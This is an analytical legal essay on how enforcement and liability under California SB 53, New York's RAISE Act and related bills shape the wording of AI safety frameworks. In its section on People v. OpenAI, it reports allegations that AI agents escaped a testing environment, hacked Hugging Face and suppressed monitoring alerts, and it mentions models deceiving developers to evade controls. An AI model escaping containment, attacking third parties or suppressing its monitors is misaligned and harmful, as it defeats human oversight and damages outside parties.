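The argument about court orders may not hold for SB 53, though. According to the committee's September analysis, SB 1047 would have let the attorney general seek an injunction, damages and legal fees. SB 53's penalty section provides only for a civil penalty. An attorney general who wanted to take a model off the market would probably have to rely on another law, such as California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

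People who stress these wider losses usually conclude that companies will take more care, but companies may also write more cautiously. Suppose an investigation costs $10 million whether or not the state wins. In the earlier example, the developer faced a suit in 5% of years under the specific promise and in 1.25% under the guarded one. The expected cost of investigation is $500,000 a year with the specific promise and $125,000 with the guarded one. Guarding the promise therefore saves $375,000 a year, ten times what it saves in penalties at the Californian maximum.

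The effect of bad publicity on a framework's wording depends on what goes wrong. A company breaking its own 24-hour safety rule makes an easier and more interesting story than a dispute about whether its steps were reasonable, so the risk of such stories encourages guarded wording. But if a model helps somebody kill 50 people, journalists and customers won't care much whether the framework contained the words "where practicable". Fear of that outcome gives a developer a reason to be careful, but not to make its framework vague.

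The critics are right that the formal penalty for one violation in California is too small to change much by itself. If the wider losses are as large as the other side believes, the law puts more pressure on companies than its maximum penalty suggests, but some of that pressure affects how they word their frameworks. How much depends on whether the losses follow from a breach of the text or from actual harm.

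### What happened to privacy policies

Europe has already tried large fines on privacy policies, another kind of document that companies write about themselves. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, took effect on 25 May 2018 with fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, slightly above the AI Act's ceiling for general-purpose models. *The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR* (Linden, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2018), whose data run to May 2019, compared 6,278 English-language privacy policies from before and after the GDPR took effect.

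The researchers built two overlapping samples of policies from popular websites. One contained 3,084 policies from sites popular in EU countries, and the other contained 3,592 from around the world, with 398 policies in both. For each site, they took a stable version from before the law applied and the most recent version from afterwards, using the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine for old copies. Software trained on 115 hand-labelled policies then divided each policy into short passages and labelled what they covered, such as the purpose of collecting data or how long the company kept it.

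The average policy in the EU sample grew from 1,936 words to 2,621, an increase of 35%, and the worldwide average grew by 25%. Sentence structure barely changed, and sentences still averaged more than 40 words, even though the GDPR requires "clear and plain language".

Coverage improved too, mostly on subjects that companies had neglected. Coverage of data retention, meaning how long and why a company keeps information, improved the most, by 52% in the EU sample and 31% in the worldwide one. Coverage of users' rights to see, correct or delete their data improved by 21% and 13%. There was no major change in coverage of subjects that most policies already mentioned, such as the company's own collection of data.

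The results on specificity are the most relevant to guarded wording. Linden and colleagues distinguished sentences such as "We collect your personal information" from those that name the type of information, such as health data. They scored each policy's specificity on eight questions, including how the company obtains data and why it shares them.

| | EU sample | Worldwide sample |
|---|---|---|
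| More specific than before | 25.2% | 19.4% |
| Less specific than before | 22.7% | 17.8% |

Linden and colleagues conclude that policies became more specific on average. Their scores support this, but by a small margin. Among policies in the EU sample whose specificity changed, only about 53% improved. They attribute the declines in specificity to companies that tried to cover more practices but described them in general terms. More than 58% of the policies that improved their coverage of data retention were still not fully specific about it.

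In one of their examples of lower specificity, the website hrc.org added a passage after the GDPR allowing it to release information if, "in our sole discretion, such disclosure is reasonably necessary" for several broad purposes. The passage doesn't name the type of information. Its wording would be familiar to readers of AI safety frameworks. In an example of higher specificity, legacy.com's old policy listed the information it might collect, and the new one also explained that users provide it when they register.

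The measurements have weaknesses that matter when the margin is two or three percentage points. The researchers compared the software with human experts on 15 policies, for coverage and for compliance with particular requirements, and found that it disagreed with the experts only a little more often than they disagreed with one another. They could not make this comparison for specificity. Two of the eight specificity scores also rose with the number of purposes a policy named, so a company that reserved the right to use data for every purpose on the researchers' list would get full marks on both, even though it had promised its users almost nothing.

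Even perfect measurements couldn't separate the effect of the GDPR's fines from that of its new content duties, because both began on the same day. The GDPR required companies to disclose why they used personal data, who received it, how long they would keep it and several other matters. A company that added a paragraph on retention might have feared losing 4% of its revenue, or its lawyers might have been following the list of required disclosures, and its policy would have grown longer in either case.

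The worldwide sample doesn't separate the effect of the fines from the effect of the duties. It changed less than the EU sample, which suggests that the GDPR had some effect, but websites in the EU were more exposed to both the duties and the fines. The worldwide sample is also partly European, since it deliberately includes European sites and shares 398 policies with the EU sample. A useful comparison group would have had the same content duties and much smaller fines.

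Evidence from earlier privacy laws hints that content duties explain much of the growth. Linden and colleagues cite a study of 24 documents from nine American healthcare websites, which found that policies became more descriptive but less clear after a federal health privacy law. They report that earlier research on privacy regulation found much the same pattern. Those studies did not compare penalties, so they can't show that the size of a fine is unimportant, but they make it risky to credit the GDPR's fines with changes that other laws had also produced.

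The GDPR evidence counts against the prediction that large fines consistently make companies write vaguely, because specificity rose about as often as it fell. One would expect this if the fines made companies fear both breaking a promise and giving an inadequate description, but it could also happen if the fines had no effect on specificity.

California and New York require frameworks to cover almost the same topics, and New York's repeat penalty is three times as high. But New York also requires developers to describe their practices "in detail", so any difference in wording could come from either the content duty or the fine. If a company publishes one framework for both states, there will be no difference in wording to measure.

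## Enforcement by an attorney general alone

A penalty deters only if somebody is likely to sue for it. The drafting example assumed a 25% chance that someone would detect a breach and bring a case. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, and the attorney general is an elected official who has many other laws to enforce and can choose which cases to bring.

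### How a case starts

The developer's own reports are the least promising source of evidence. Large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, as the law firm O'Melveny explains. They must also tell that office about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. But SB 53 defines these incidents narrowly, and most categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophic risk that has come about. The exception is when a model, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. A developer that promised to suspend a model within 24 hours but took 30 hours would therefore not normally have to report the delay.

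Employees know more than outsiders about whether a developer follows its framework. SB 53 requires large developers to run internal whistleblower channels, and Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* adds that whistleblowers can sue, and recover legal fees, if a company violates their rights. Such a suit concerns only how the company treated the employee, so an employee who wants the framework enforced has to go to the attorney general.

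Specific wording makes it easier for employees to recognize and report a breach. If a framework promises to take a model offline within 24 hours, an engineer who sees it still online at hour 30 knows that the company has broken its promise. She might need a lawyer to tell her whether the company failed to take "reasonable steps". The attorney general is therefore more likely to hear about a breach of the specific promise, which gives a cautious company lawyer another reason to qualify it.

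Outsiders can compare what a company published with what they can see of its conduct, and they can complain to the attorney general, who may welcome the help. In November 2026, the office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, publicly asked anyone with relevant information about OpenAI to contact the office, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

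Before suing, the attorney general can issue an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for documents and answers. Bonta served one on OpenAI in September 2026 (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The power comes from California's general law on state investigations. SB 53 provides no inspectors or routine audits.

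A subpoena doesn't guarantee a useful answer. California says OpenAI answered its subpoena with a little public information, some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. The state sued about seven weeks after serving the subpoena, and the lawsuit should let it demand documents and testimony under a judge's supervision.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

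The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, publicly claimed in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own safety framework required. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity capability. At that level, the framework required safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims that its developer did not intend.

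The two sides disagreed about what triggered the requirement.

| Type of model | The Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| High cyber capability, and able to work alone for long periods | Safeguards required | Safeguards required |
| High cyber capability only | Safeguards required | Safeguards not required |

OpenAI put GPT-5.3-Codex in the bottom row. It said that the framework's wording was ambiguous, that it had intended the safeguards for models with both abilities, and that it was confident it had complied with the law. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

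OpenAI had published both the framework and a safety report on the model, so The Midas Project could make its case without a leak. The framework was specific enough for an outsider to allege a breach, but OpenAI could still deny the breach because the framework was loosely worded.

A court would have had to decide how much weight to give a company's later explanation of its own text. In contract disputes, courts often read an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it. If they treated frameworks the same way, ambiguity would be a liability for the developer, but if they accepted the developer's explanation, it could use any ambiguity to qualify its commitments after the event. An attorney general's silence doesn't show how the question should be answered, since she may think the claim is wrong, think it is right but too small to pursue, or still be investigating.

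### New York's second agency

New York splits the work between two agencies. An office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers, receives incident reports and can make rules. The attorney general sues developers that break their frameworks.

The attorney general's office could change how companies write their frameworks without taking anyone to court. For example, it could issue a rule that a description "in detail" must name a deadline and a responsible officer. The attorney general would then only have to show that the deadline was missing, and a developer with a vague framework would be much more likely to lose in court.

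The drawback is that the officials who come to know the frameworks best must persuade a separate agency, with its own priorities, to act on a breach. The RAISE Act is not yet in force, so no one knows yet how well the two agencies will cooperate.

### Which cases an attorney general picks

California Attorney General Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's recent AI laws, according to *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, by Hirst and Hossain of the law firm Jenner & Block. One expert is not many, but SB 53's framework duties cover perhaps five to eight companies, and a small team can read that many frameworks.

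A shortage of staff doesn't by itself favour guarded wording. In the drafting example, the specific promise carried a 16% chance each year of a departure that a reviewer would call a breach (20% × 80%), and the guarded promise carried a 1% chance (5% × 20%). Let q be the chance that the attorney general detects such a departure and sues, w the chance that she challenges vague wording, and r the chance that she wins that challenge. If every loss costs the company the same, the two promises are equally risky when

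> 16% × q = 1% × q + w × r
>
> r = 15% × q / w

The table applies this to four invented attorneys general.

| Attorney general | Sues over conduct (q) | Challenges vague wording (w) | Specific wording is safer if r exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has plenty of staff | 25% | 25% | 15% |
| Is short of staff and cuts both kinds of case equally | 5% | 5% | 15% |
| Is short of staff and keeps mainly the cases with victims | 5% | 1% | 75% |
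| Reads every framework but seldom investigates conduct | 5% | 25% | 3% |

Reducing both kinds of case by the same proportion lowers the stakes but does not move the break-even point, which depends on the mix of cases. If an attorney general acts only after something has gone wrong, vague wording carries almost no legal risk.

An elected attorney general is probably closest to the third row. A challenge to the words "where practicable" has no victims and would attract little publicity. But it would cost little to bring, and an attorney general who wanted to establish what SB 53 requires could sue over the vaguest framework.

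Elections can change these priorities. Democrats gained attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas in the 2026 midterms, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But party does not reliably predict who will sue an AI company. Florida's Republican attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, and Pennsylvania's, also a Republican, joined a coalition of 15 states demanding answers about OpenAI's security (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

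California also has a financial reason to be lenient with these companies. The Los Angeles Times cites a finding that the state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and says the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Even so, Bonta sued OpenAI 13 days after the midterms.

Many cases settle before a court rules. A settlement can leave the meaning of "reasonable steps" open, which gives other companies little guidance, but it can also let an attorney general write the developer's commitments. Bonta did something similar when he cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025. He signed a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026),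 which relays Politico's reporting. A developer that expects to negotiate might prefer to keep its framework vague and save specific promises for the negotiation.

### The threat of federal preemption

Congress can override, or "preempt", state law. It had not done so for AI by 2 December 2026, when *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) described the states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

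The Trump administration has tried other ways to limit state AI laws, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the main ones. In a December 2025 executive order, the administration told the Justice Department to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also cut off some federal broadband money to states whose laws the administration considered "onerous". In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. Colorado rewrote that act before a court could rule on challenges from the Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

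Political pressure can stop a bill without a court ruling. A Utah bill would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans, much as SB 53 does. It cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts.

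A constitutional challenge could have the same effect as preemption. xAI has sued to block another California statute, which requires developers to summarise their training data, arguing that it compels speech and forces them to reveal trade secrets. Sokhansanj, in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, warns that companies could raise the same arguments against other transparency laws. These could include laws that mandate safety frameworks, since they also compel disclosure.

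The most relevant bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. Section 9(b) would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. She had not released the full text by the end of that month, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, according to Lau and colleagues. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, which makes the revised version more likely than the original. That version would require someone, presumably a judge, to decide whether California's duty to follow a self-written framework is more protective than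 the federal law.

The prospect of preemption lowers the expected penalties for breaking specific and guarded promises by the same proportion. If a company drafting its framework sees a 30% chance that Congress will preempt SB 53 before any case concludes, each expected penalty falls by 30%. The company then has less reason to worry about breaking either kind of promise, and more reason to prolong a case.

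An attorney general can respond by relying on a law that Congress is less likely to preempt. The FRONTIER Act would preserve state laws of general application, which presumably include California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL).

### People v. OpenAI

Bonta used that law when he sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI models. The state says the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents.

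The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the UCL and the state's public nuisance statute. Neither the caption nor the complaint's opening paragraphs cite SB 53. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes the UCL and public nuisance claims but mentions none under SB 53.

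An attorney general could still use SB 53 indirectly, through the UCL's ban on "unlawful" business practices. A plaintiff can prove such a practice by showing that the company broke another statute, so an attorney general could argue that a developer that ignored its framework violated SB 53 and therefore the UCL. It is unclear whether California makes this argument against OpenAI.

The complaint focuses more on the gap between what OpenAI told the public and what it did. No court has tested these allegations.

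| What OpenAI told the public, according to the state | What the state alleges |
|---|---|
| It monitored its models robustly. | It ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped. It learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later. |
| It tested models in environments secure enough to stop them causing real damage. | It tested models that it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment that they could exploit. |
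| It ran experimental sessions under strict control and constant oversight. | It deliberately left out or removed, during training and experiments, the safeguards it puts on its public models. |

California also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", though the opening paragraphs don't name the policies. Under SB 53, failing to follow the framework would be a violation in itself. In a UCL case about misleading statements, failing to follow an internal policy is instead evidence that the company's public assurances were untrue. The state can therefore use policies that OpenAI never published as a framework.

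The state says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (NPR, published by KPBS, 2026) notes that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly. Bonta has called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents, which could suggest that there were 80 attacks. International Business Times UK points out that the figure comes from OpenAI's own reports of lost control, and that nobody has independently confirmed 80 cyberattacks.

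California wants a judge to make OpenAI install monitoring systems and secure its testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The state also wants the company to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and each defendant to pay up to $2,500 per violation. Two OpenAI entities are named as defendants, so if the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by both, the penalties could reach $400,000.

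The maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 equals the maximum for 400 violations of the UCL. But misleading statements reach many people, and the UCL total depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of a million misled customers as a violation, the maximum would be $2.5 billion for each defendant. Court orders under the UCL could matter more than the money, since SB 53's penalty section doesn't provide for them.

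OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports on the attack, strengthened its safeguards and created a way to identify agents that depart from its instructions (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). His point about other labs may be a fair complaint about whom Bonta chose to sue, but it doesn't answer the claim that OpenAI's own statements were misleading. When International Business Times UK reported on the filing, no court had ruled on either claim.

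### What the suit implies for drafting

The state may lose, so any lesson for drafters is an inference. But if general consumer law covers what a company writes about safety outside its framework, careful wording in the framework alone gives limited protection. Suppose a developer's framework promises "reasonable steps, where practicable", while a blog post tells customers that it suspends dangerous models within a day. If a dangerous model stays online for a week, the attorney general could sue over the blog post instead of the framework.

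Vague statements aren't necessarily safe either. Most of the assurances in the complaint are general statements about monitoring and secure testing, with no deadlines or named officers. A qualifier helps a company show that it kept to the letter of a promise, but is less useful when the question is whether the statement gave people a false impression. OpenAI could answer that nobody relies on a word like "robust", and courts do sometimes dismiss such language as sales talk. The court's treatment of that defence would help show drafters how much protection vague language offers.

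Consumer law also increases the number of possible plaintiffs. Only California's attorney general can sue a developer under SB 53 for breaking its framework, but other states have their own laws against deceptive business practices. Florida's June suit over ChatGPT's safety for the public seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). If 15 attorneys general each had an independent 2% chance of suing over a misleading safety statement in a given year, the chance of at least one suit would be about 26%. A company that considers only California's attorney general will therefore underestimate its risk of being sued, though the real chance could be quite different from 26% because attorneys general copy and join one another.

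Lawyers could respond by cautiously wording everything the company says, including in blog posts, model reports and interviews. The public would then learn less about how the company manages risk. The company could instead make its conduct match what it has already said, which becomes the easier option as the number of statements to vet grows.

The public nuisance claim concerns conduct, so a developer could not defeat it by wording its documents differently. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value, and a developer can answer that only by pointing to how it tests. A developer's documents can still hurt it, because the state also argues that the attack was foreseeable, citing OpenAI's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade. According to the Associated Press, the state also cites OpenAI's later report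 that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts.

A company that candidly describes a danger may therefore give a future plaintiff evidence. That gives lawyers a reason to cut descriptions of risk as well as promises. SB 53 limits how much they can cut, since a framework must still describe how the developer decides when a model could pose a catastrophic risk.

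## Suits by private parties

A developer's candid warnings may help a future plaintiff, but the American frontier statutes give that plaintiff little legal basis for a suit. Under section 1427(2) of New York's General Business Law, as published by the New York State Senate, nothing in the RAISE Act creates "a private right of action associated with violations of this article".

California's wording is narrower. In the copy of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), only the attorney general may sue to recover the civil penalty, and the text does not address whether anyone else may seek a different remedy. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a law firm's summary, concludes that the act permits no private suit for noncompliance. That is probably right for a direct suit, because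 California courts infer a private right of action only when the legislature clearly intended one. But because SB 53 does not address other remedies, it leaves more room for indirect claims than New York's express refusal of a private right of action.

The one exception is in California, where SB 53 lets employees sue over retaliation for whistleblowing if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Once the employee shows that their report contributed to the retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way even without the report.

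The framework's wording affects this protection. An employee needs reasonable cause to believe that her report reveals a catastrophic danger or a violation of the statute, and breaking the framework is a violation. An engineer who reports a breach of a 24-hour rule clearly has reasonable cause. If the framework instead promised "reasonable steps, where practicable", the developer can argue that she lacked it. So a lawyer who hedges a commitment also weakens the protection of employees who might report a breach of it, perhaps without intending to.

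### Bills that would let more people sue

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and create a federal claim for the harm they cause, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. Individuals could sue for defective design, failure to warn and breach of an express warranty, among other things. An express warranty is a factual promise to a buyer, and a more exact promise is easier to enforce, so a drafter would have a reason to be vague. Liability for failure to warn would give the drafter a reason to disclose dangers, while a claim for defective design depends mostly on the product. The bill would also cover harm from before its enactment, as the National Law Review points out, so a developer could face claims over promises it has already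 published.

In October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The same month Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make developers civilly and criminally liable if they had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place (MeriTalk, *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*). A framework that candidly reported a model's hacking ability would help prove that the developer knew about it.

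Other federal proposals rely mainly on public officials. Under the FRONTIER Act, the federal attorney general and participating state attorneys general could seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The act's exception for generally applicable laws would presumably leave private plaintiffs the indirect routes described below. A Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). That duty would help private plaintiffs only if Congress also allowed them to sue over it.

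*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, goes much further. It would make a developer strictly liable if its model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or caused at least $1 billion in property damage. Victims could sue individually or as a class, and they wouldn't have to prove carelessness. The wording of a framework would hardly matter in such a case, because the developer would have to pay whether or not it had kept its promises. The bill would therefore remove the legal reward for guarded wording, but only for very large harms. A developer that skipped a test without causing such harm would owe nothing under the bill.

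An Illinois bill takes almost the opposite approach. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), introduced in February, would protect a developer from liability for critical harms if it published a safety protocol and a transparency report and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI testified in favour of a state bill limiting liability for catastrophic harm, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*. Such protection gives companies a strong reason to publish these documents, but little reason to make them precise if a few general paragraphs are enough to qualify. A precise protocol could even weaken the protection, since knowingly ignoring a clear rule looks more reckless than misjudging what was "practicable".

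### Indirect routes to court

Both frontier statutes leave existing rights and remedies intact. New York's does so in section 1424, which appears in the New York State Senate's *Duties and obligations* (2026). A private claimant could therefore use a framework in a lawsuit under another law without waiting for these bills.

| Route | What the claimant must prove | What the claimant can win |
|---|---|---|
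| California's UCL | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practice that cost the claimant money or property | Restitution and a court order |
| Negligence | A duty of care, a breach of it, and an injury that the breach caused | Damages |
| Securities fraud | A materially false or misleading statement, intent or recklessness, reliance, and a loss that the falsehood caused | Damages |
| EU representative action | An infringement of the AI Act that harms, or may harm, consumers' collective interests | A court order, and redress where national law allows it |

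**Unfair competition.** Both private claimants and an attorney general can base a UCL claim on a breach of another statute, which lawyers call "borrowing" the statute. They can do so even if the borrowed statute has no private right of action. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), the California Supreme Court allowed a private UCL suit that borrowed a criminal law against selling cigarettes to minors, which gave private parties no right to sue. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the court allowed customers to borrow a federal banking law even though Congress had repealed that law's private right of action.

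A developer could reply that SB 53 reserves enforcement to the attorney general. But the reservation covers only the civil penalty, and private UCL claimants cannot collect civil penalties anyway. SB 53 also has no clause preventing borrowing, though the legislature has written one before. California's main consumer privacy law provides that none of its terms may serve as the basis for a private suit under any other law. The claimant's argument seems stronger, though a court might still decide that private suits would disrupt the scheme the legislature chose.

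Showing a loss would be harder. A subscriber might argue that she paid for a model because the company promised to suspend dangerous versions within 24 hours. *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011) supports her, because it held that buyers lose money when they purchase something they would not have bought without a false label. But she would need to have relied on the promise, and few subscribers read safety frameworks.

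Restitution could still exceed SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation. If a million subscribers each paid $240 a year, and a court decided that the broken promise accounted for 2% of the price, restitution would come to $4.8 million. A cyberattack victim who never paid the developer could not recover her losses this way, because restitution returns only what the developer took from the claimant. She might still obtain a court order.

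New York's consumer law also lets private parties sue over deceptive practices. In *Schlessinger v. Valspar* (2013), however, the state's highest court refused to let consumers use it merely to enforce a statute that gave them no right to sue, and required them to show deception as well. A claimant in New York would therefore need to prove that the developer's statement was misleading, not just that the developer broke a commitment.

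**Negligence.** A framework can be evidence of what reasonable care requires. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), the California Supreme Court treated an employer's safety rules as admissible evidence of the standard of care. New York's highest court, however, ruled in *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005) that breaking an internal rule is not negligence in itself, and that a rule demanding more than ordinary care cannot be the basis for liability. A promise to exceed ordinary care is therefore safer for a developer in New York than in California.

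California claimants may also benefit from the state's Evidence Code, under which a court presumes negligence if a defendant violated a statute and thereby caused the kind of injury the statute was meant to prevent, to someone it was meant to protect. A developer that violates its own framework also violates SB 53. If a court applied the presumption, the developer would have to show that it acted as a reasonable company trying to obey the law would have. Guarded wording in the framework would make it harder to prove the violation that triggers the presumption.

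Even so, guarded wording protects a company less in a negligence case than in a case about the framework itself. A jury has to consider what a reasonable developer would have done, and it may look at what rivals promise. A company with a vague framework could compare badly with four competitors that suspend dangerous models within a day.

Causation would often be the hardest thing to prove. If a criminal used a model to make a weapon, the victims would have to show that the broken commitment made a difference. The developer could blame the criminal, and section 1427(3) of the RAISE Act preserves its right to argue that someone else was responsible. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents, and a claimant can use a specific framework to identify which ones to demand. The Future of Life Institute therefore overstates the problem when it calls proving negligence an "impossible burden"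 because a few companies hold the evidence. But a claimant still needs enough facts for the lawsuit to reach the stage where the company must hand over documents.

**Securities fraud.** Investors in a listed company can sue if a false safety statement inflated the share price and they lost money when the truth emerged. They must plead facts that strongly suggest intent or recklessness. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* excludes a fall in the value of equity from its definition of property damage, and SB 53 has a similar rule. These exclusions apply only under the frontier statutes, so they don't bar a securities claim.

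Securities law also gives lawyers a reason to leave things out rather than describe them loosely, as far as the content duty allows. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that pure silence does not support a claim under the main antifraud rule, although a half-truth can. A company that mentions outside testing but conceals that it skipped the last two tests therefore faces more risk than one that never mentions testing.

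**European representative actions.** Article 110 of the AI Act adds the Act to the laws that designated bodies, such as consumer associations, can enforce under the EU's 2020 directive on representative actions. An association seeking an order to stop an infringement does not have to prove that any consumer lost money or that the company was at fault. Compensation is harder to obtain, because the association must find a right to it in national or other EU law.

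The association must also show that the provider infringed the Act, and a broken promise in a framework would only be evidence of an infringement. The provider could object that the Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the duties for general-purpose models. The association could reply that this power excludes other regulators but not the courts. If the association won that argument, the case would depend on whether the provider had assessed and reduced its risks properly, so guarded wording in the framework might not help the provider much.

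### How more suits would change the wording

The best argument for private suits is that more people would look for breaches, and a claimant's lawyer needs neither a state budget nor political approval. But private suits would add more cases about losses than about vague wording. A person who lost money after a developer left a dangerous model online has something to claim, but finding the words "where practicable" unhelpful is usually not enough.

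Private suits can raise the break-even point. In the earlier example, the understaffed attorney general had a 5% chance of bringing either kind of case, and specific wording was legally safer once the reviewer would reject more than 15% of the vague texts that came up for review. If private claimants raise the chance of a suit over conduct to 20% but don't challenge vagueness, the break-even point rises to 60%.

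The same increase also gives the developer more reason to keep its promises. If a breach costs $30 million, halving departures from the specific promise saves $120,000 a year when the chance of suit is 5%, and $480,000 when it is 20%. Under the guarded promise, the saving rises only from $7,500 to $30,000. Private suits therefore improve safety most if a content duty already prevents the developer from switching to vague language.

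Opponents of private suits worry about weak claims, because defending a lawsuit can cost millions of dollars and a company may settle a case it would probably win. A specific promise can be easier to defend than a guarded one, so this risk doesn't necessarily favour guarded wording. If a company promised to act within 24 hours and its logs show that it acted in 20, it can prove that it complied, whereas if it promised "reasonable steps", both sides may need expert witnesses. This advantage often comes late, however, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case at the outset generally assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true. Leaving the promise out protects the company better at that stage, since a claimant cannot quote a promise the company never made.

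The most serious objection to private suits is that companies would disclose less. SB 53 and the RAISE Act prevent them from withholding a framework, but they can still cut detail from it and drop blog posts, interviews and voluntary policies. Companies would have more reason to do so if claimants' lawyers concentrated on statements that millions of customers saw, which offer larger recoveries than an obscure but dangerous breach of an internal testing rule.

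### Kasky v. Nike

A California case tested part of this argument. In the 1990s critics accused Nike of tolerating abuse and illegal working conditions in the Asian factories that made its shoes. Nike responded in press releases and in letters to newspapers, university presidents and athletic directors, saying, among other things, that the workers earned on average twice the local minimum wage and that the factories obeyed health and safety laws. Marc Kasky, an activist in San Francisco, sued in 1998 under the UCL and the state's false advertising law. He claimed no loss of his own, because anyone could then bring a UCL case on behalf of the public.

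The lower courts dismissed the case on free speech grounds, but in May 2002 the California Supreme Court revived it by four votes to three. The majority held that Nike's statements were commercial speech, which a state may regulate to prevent deception, because Nike was a business addressing actual or potential customers and making factual claims about its own operations. The court did not decide whether the claims were false. A developer's blog post about how carefully it tests its models might well meet the same test, but it is harder to say whether a framework that a statute forces the developer to publish would.

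Nike had issued its first corporate responsibility report in 2001. After the ruling, it decided not to issue the next one and to severely restrict any statements to the media about social issues that could reach Californians. Justice Stephen Breyer cited these decisions when the US Supreme Court dismissed Nike's appeal in June 2003 without ruling on the free speech question. The parties settled that September, and Nike agreed to pay $1.5 million to the Fair Labor Association, which monitors working conditions in factories.

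Nike gave up a whole report before any court had found a sentence false, which supports the prediction that private suits make companies disclose less. But Nike was also trying to persuade the Supreme Court that the ruling suppressed speech, so it had a reason to publicize its decision. Nike is also only one company, and there is no similar company that wasn't being sued to compare it with.

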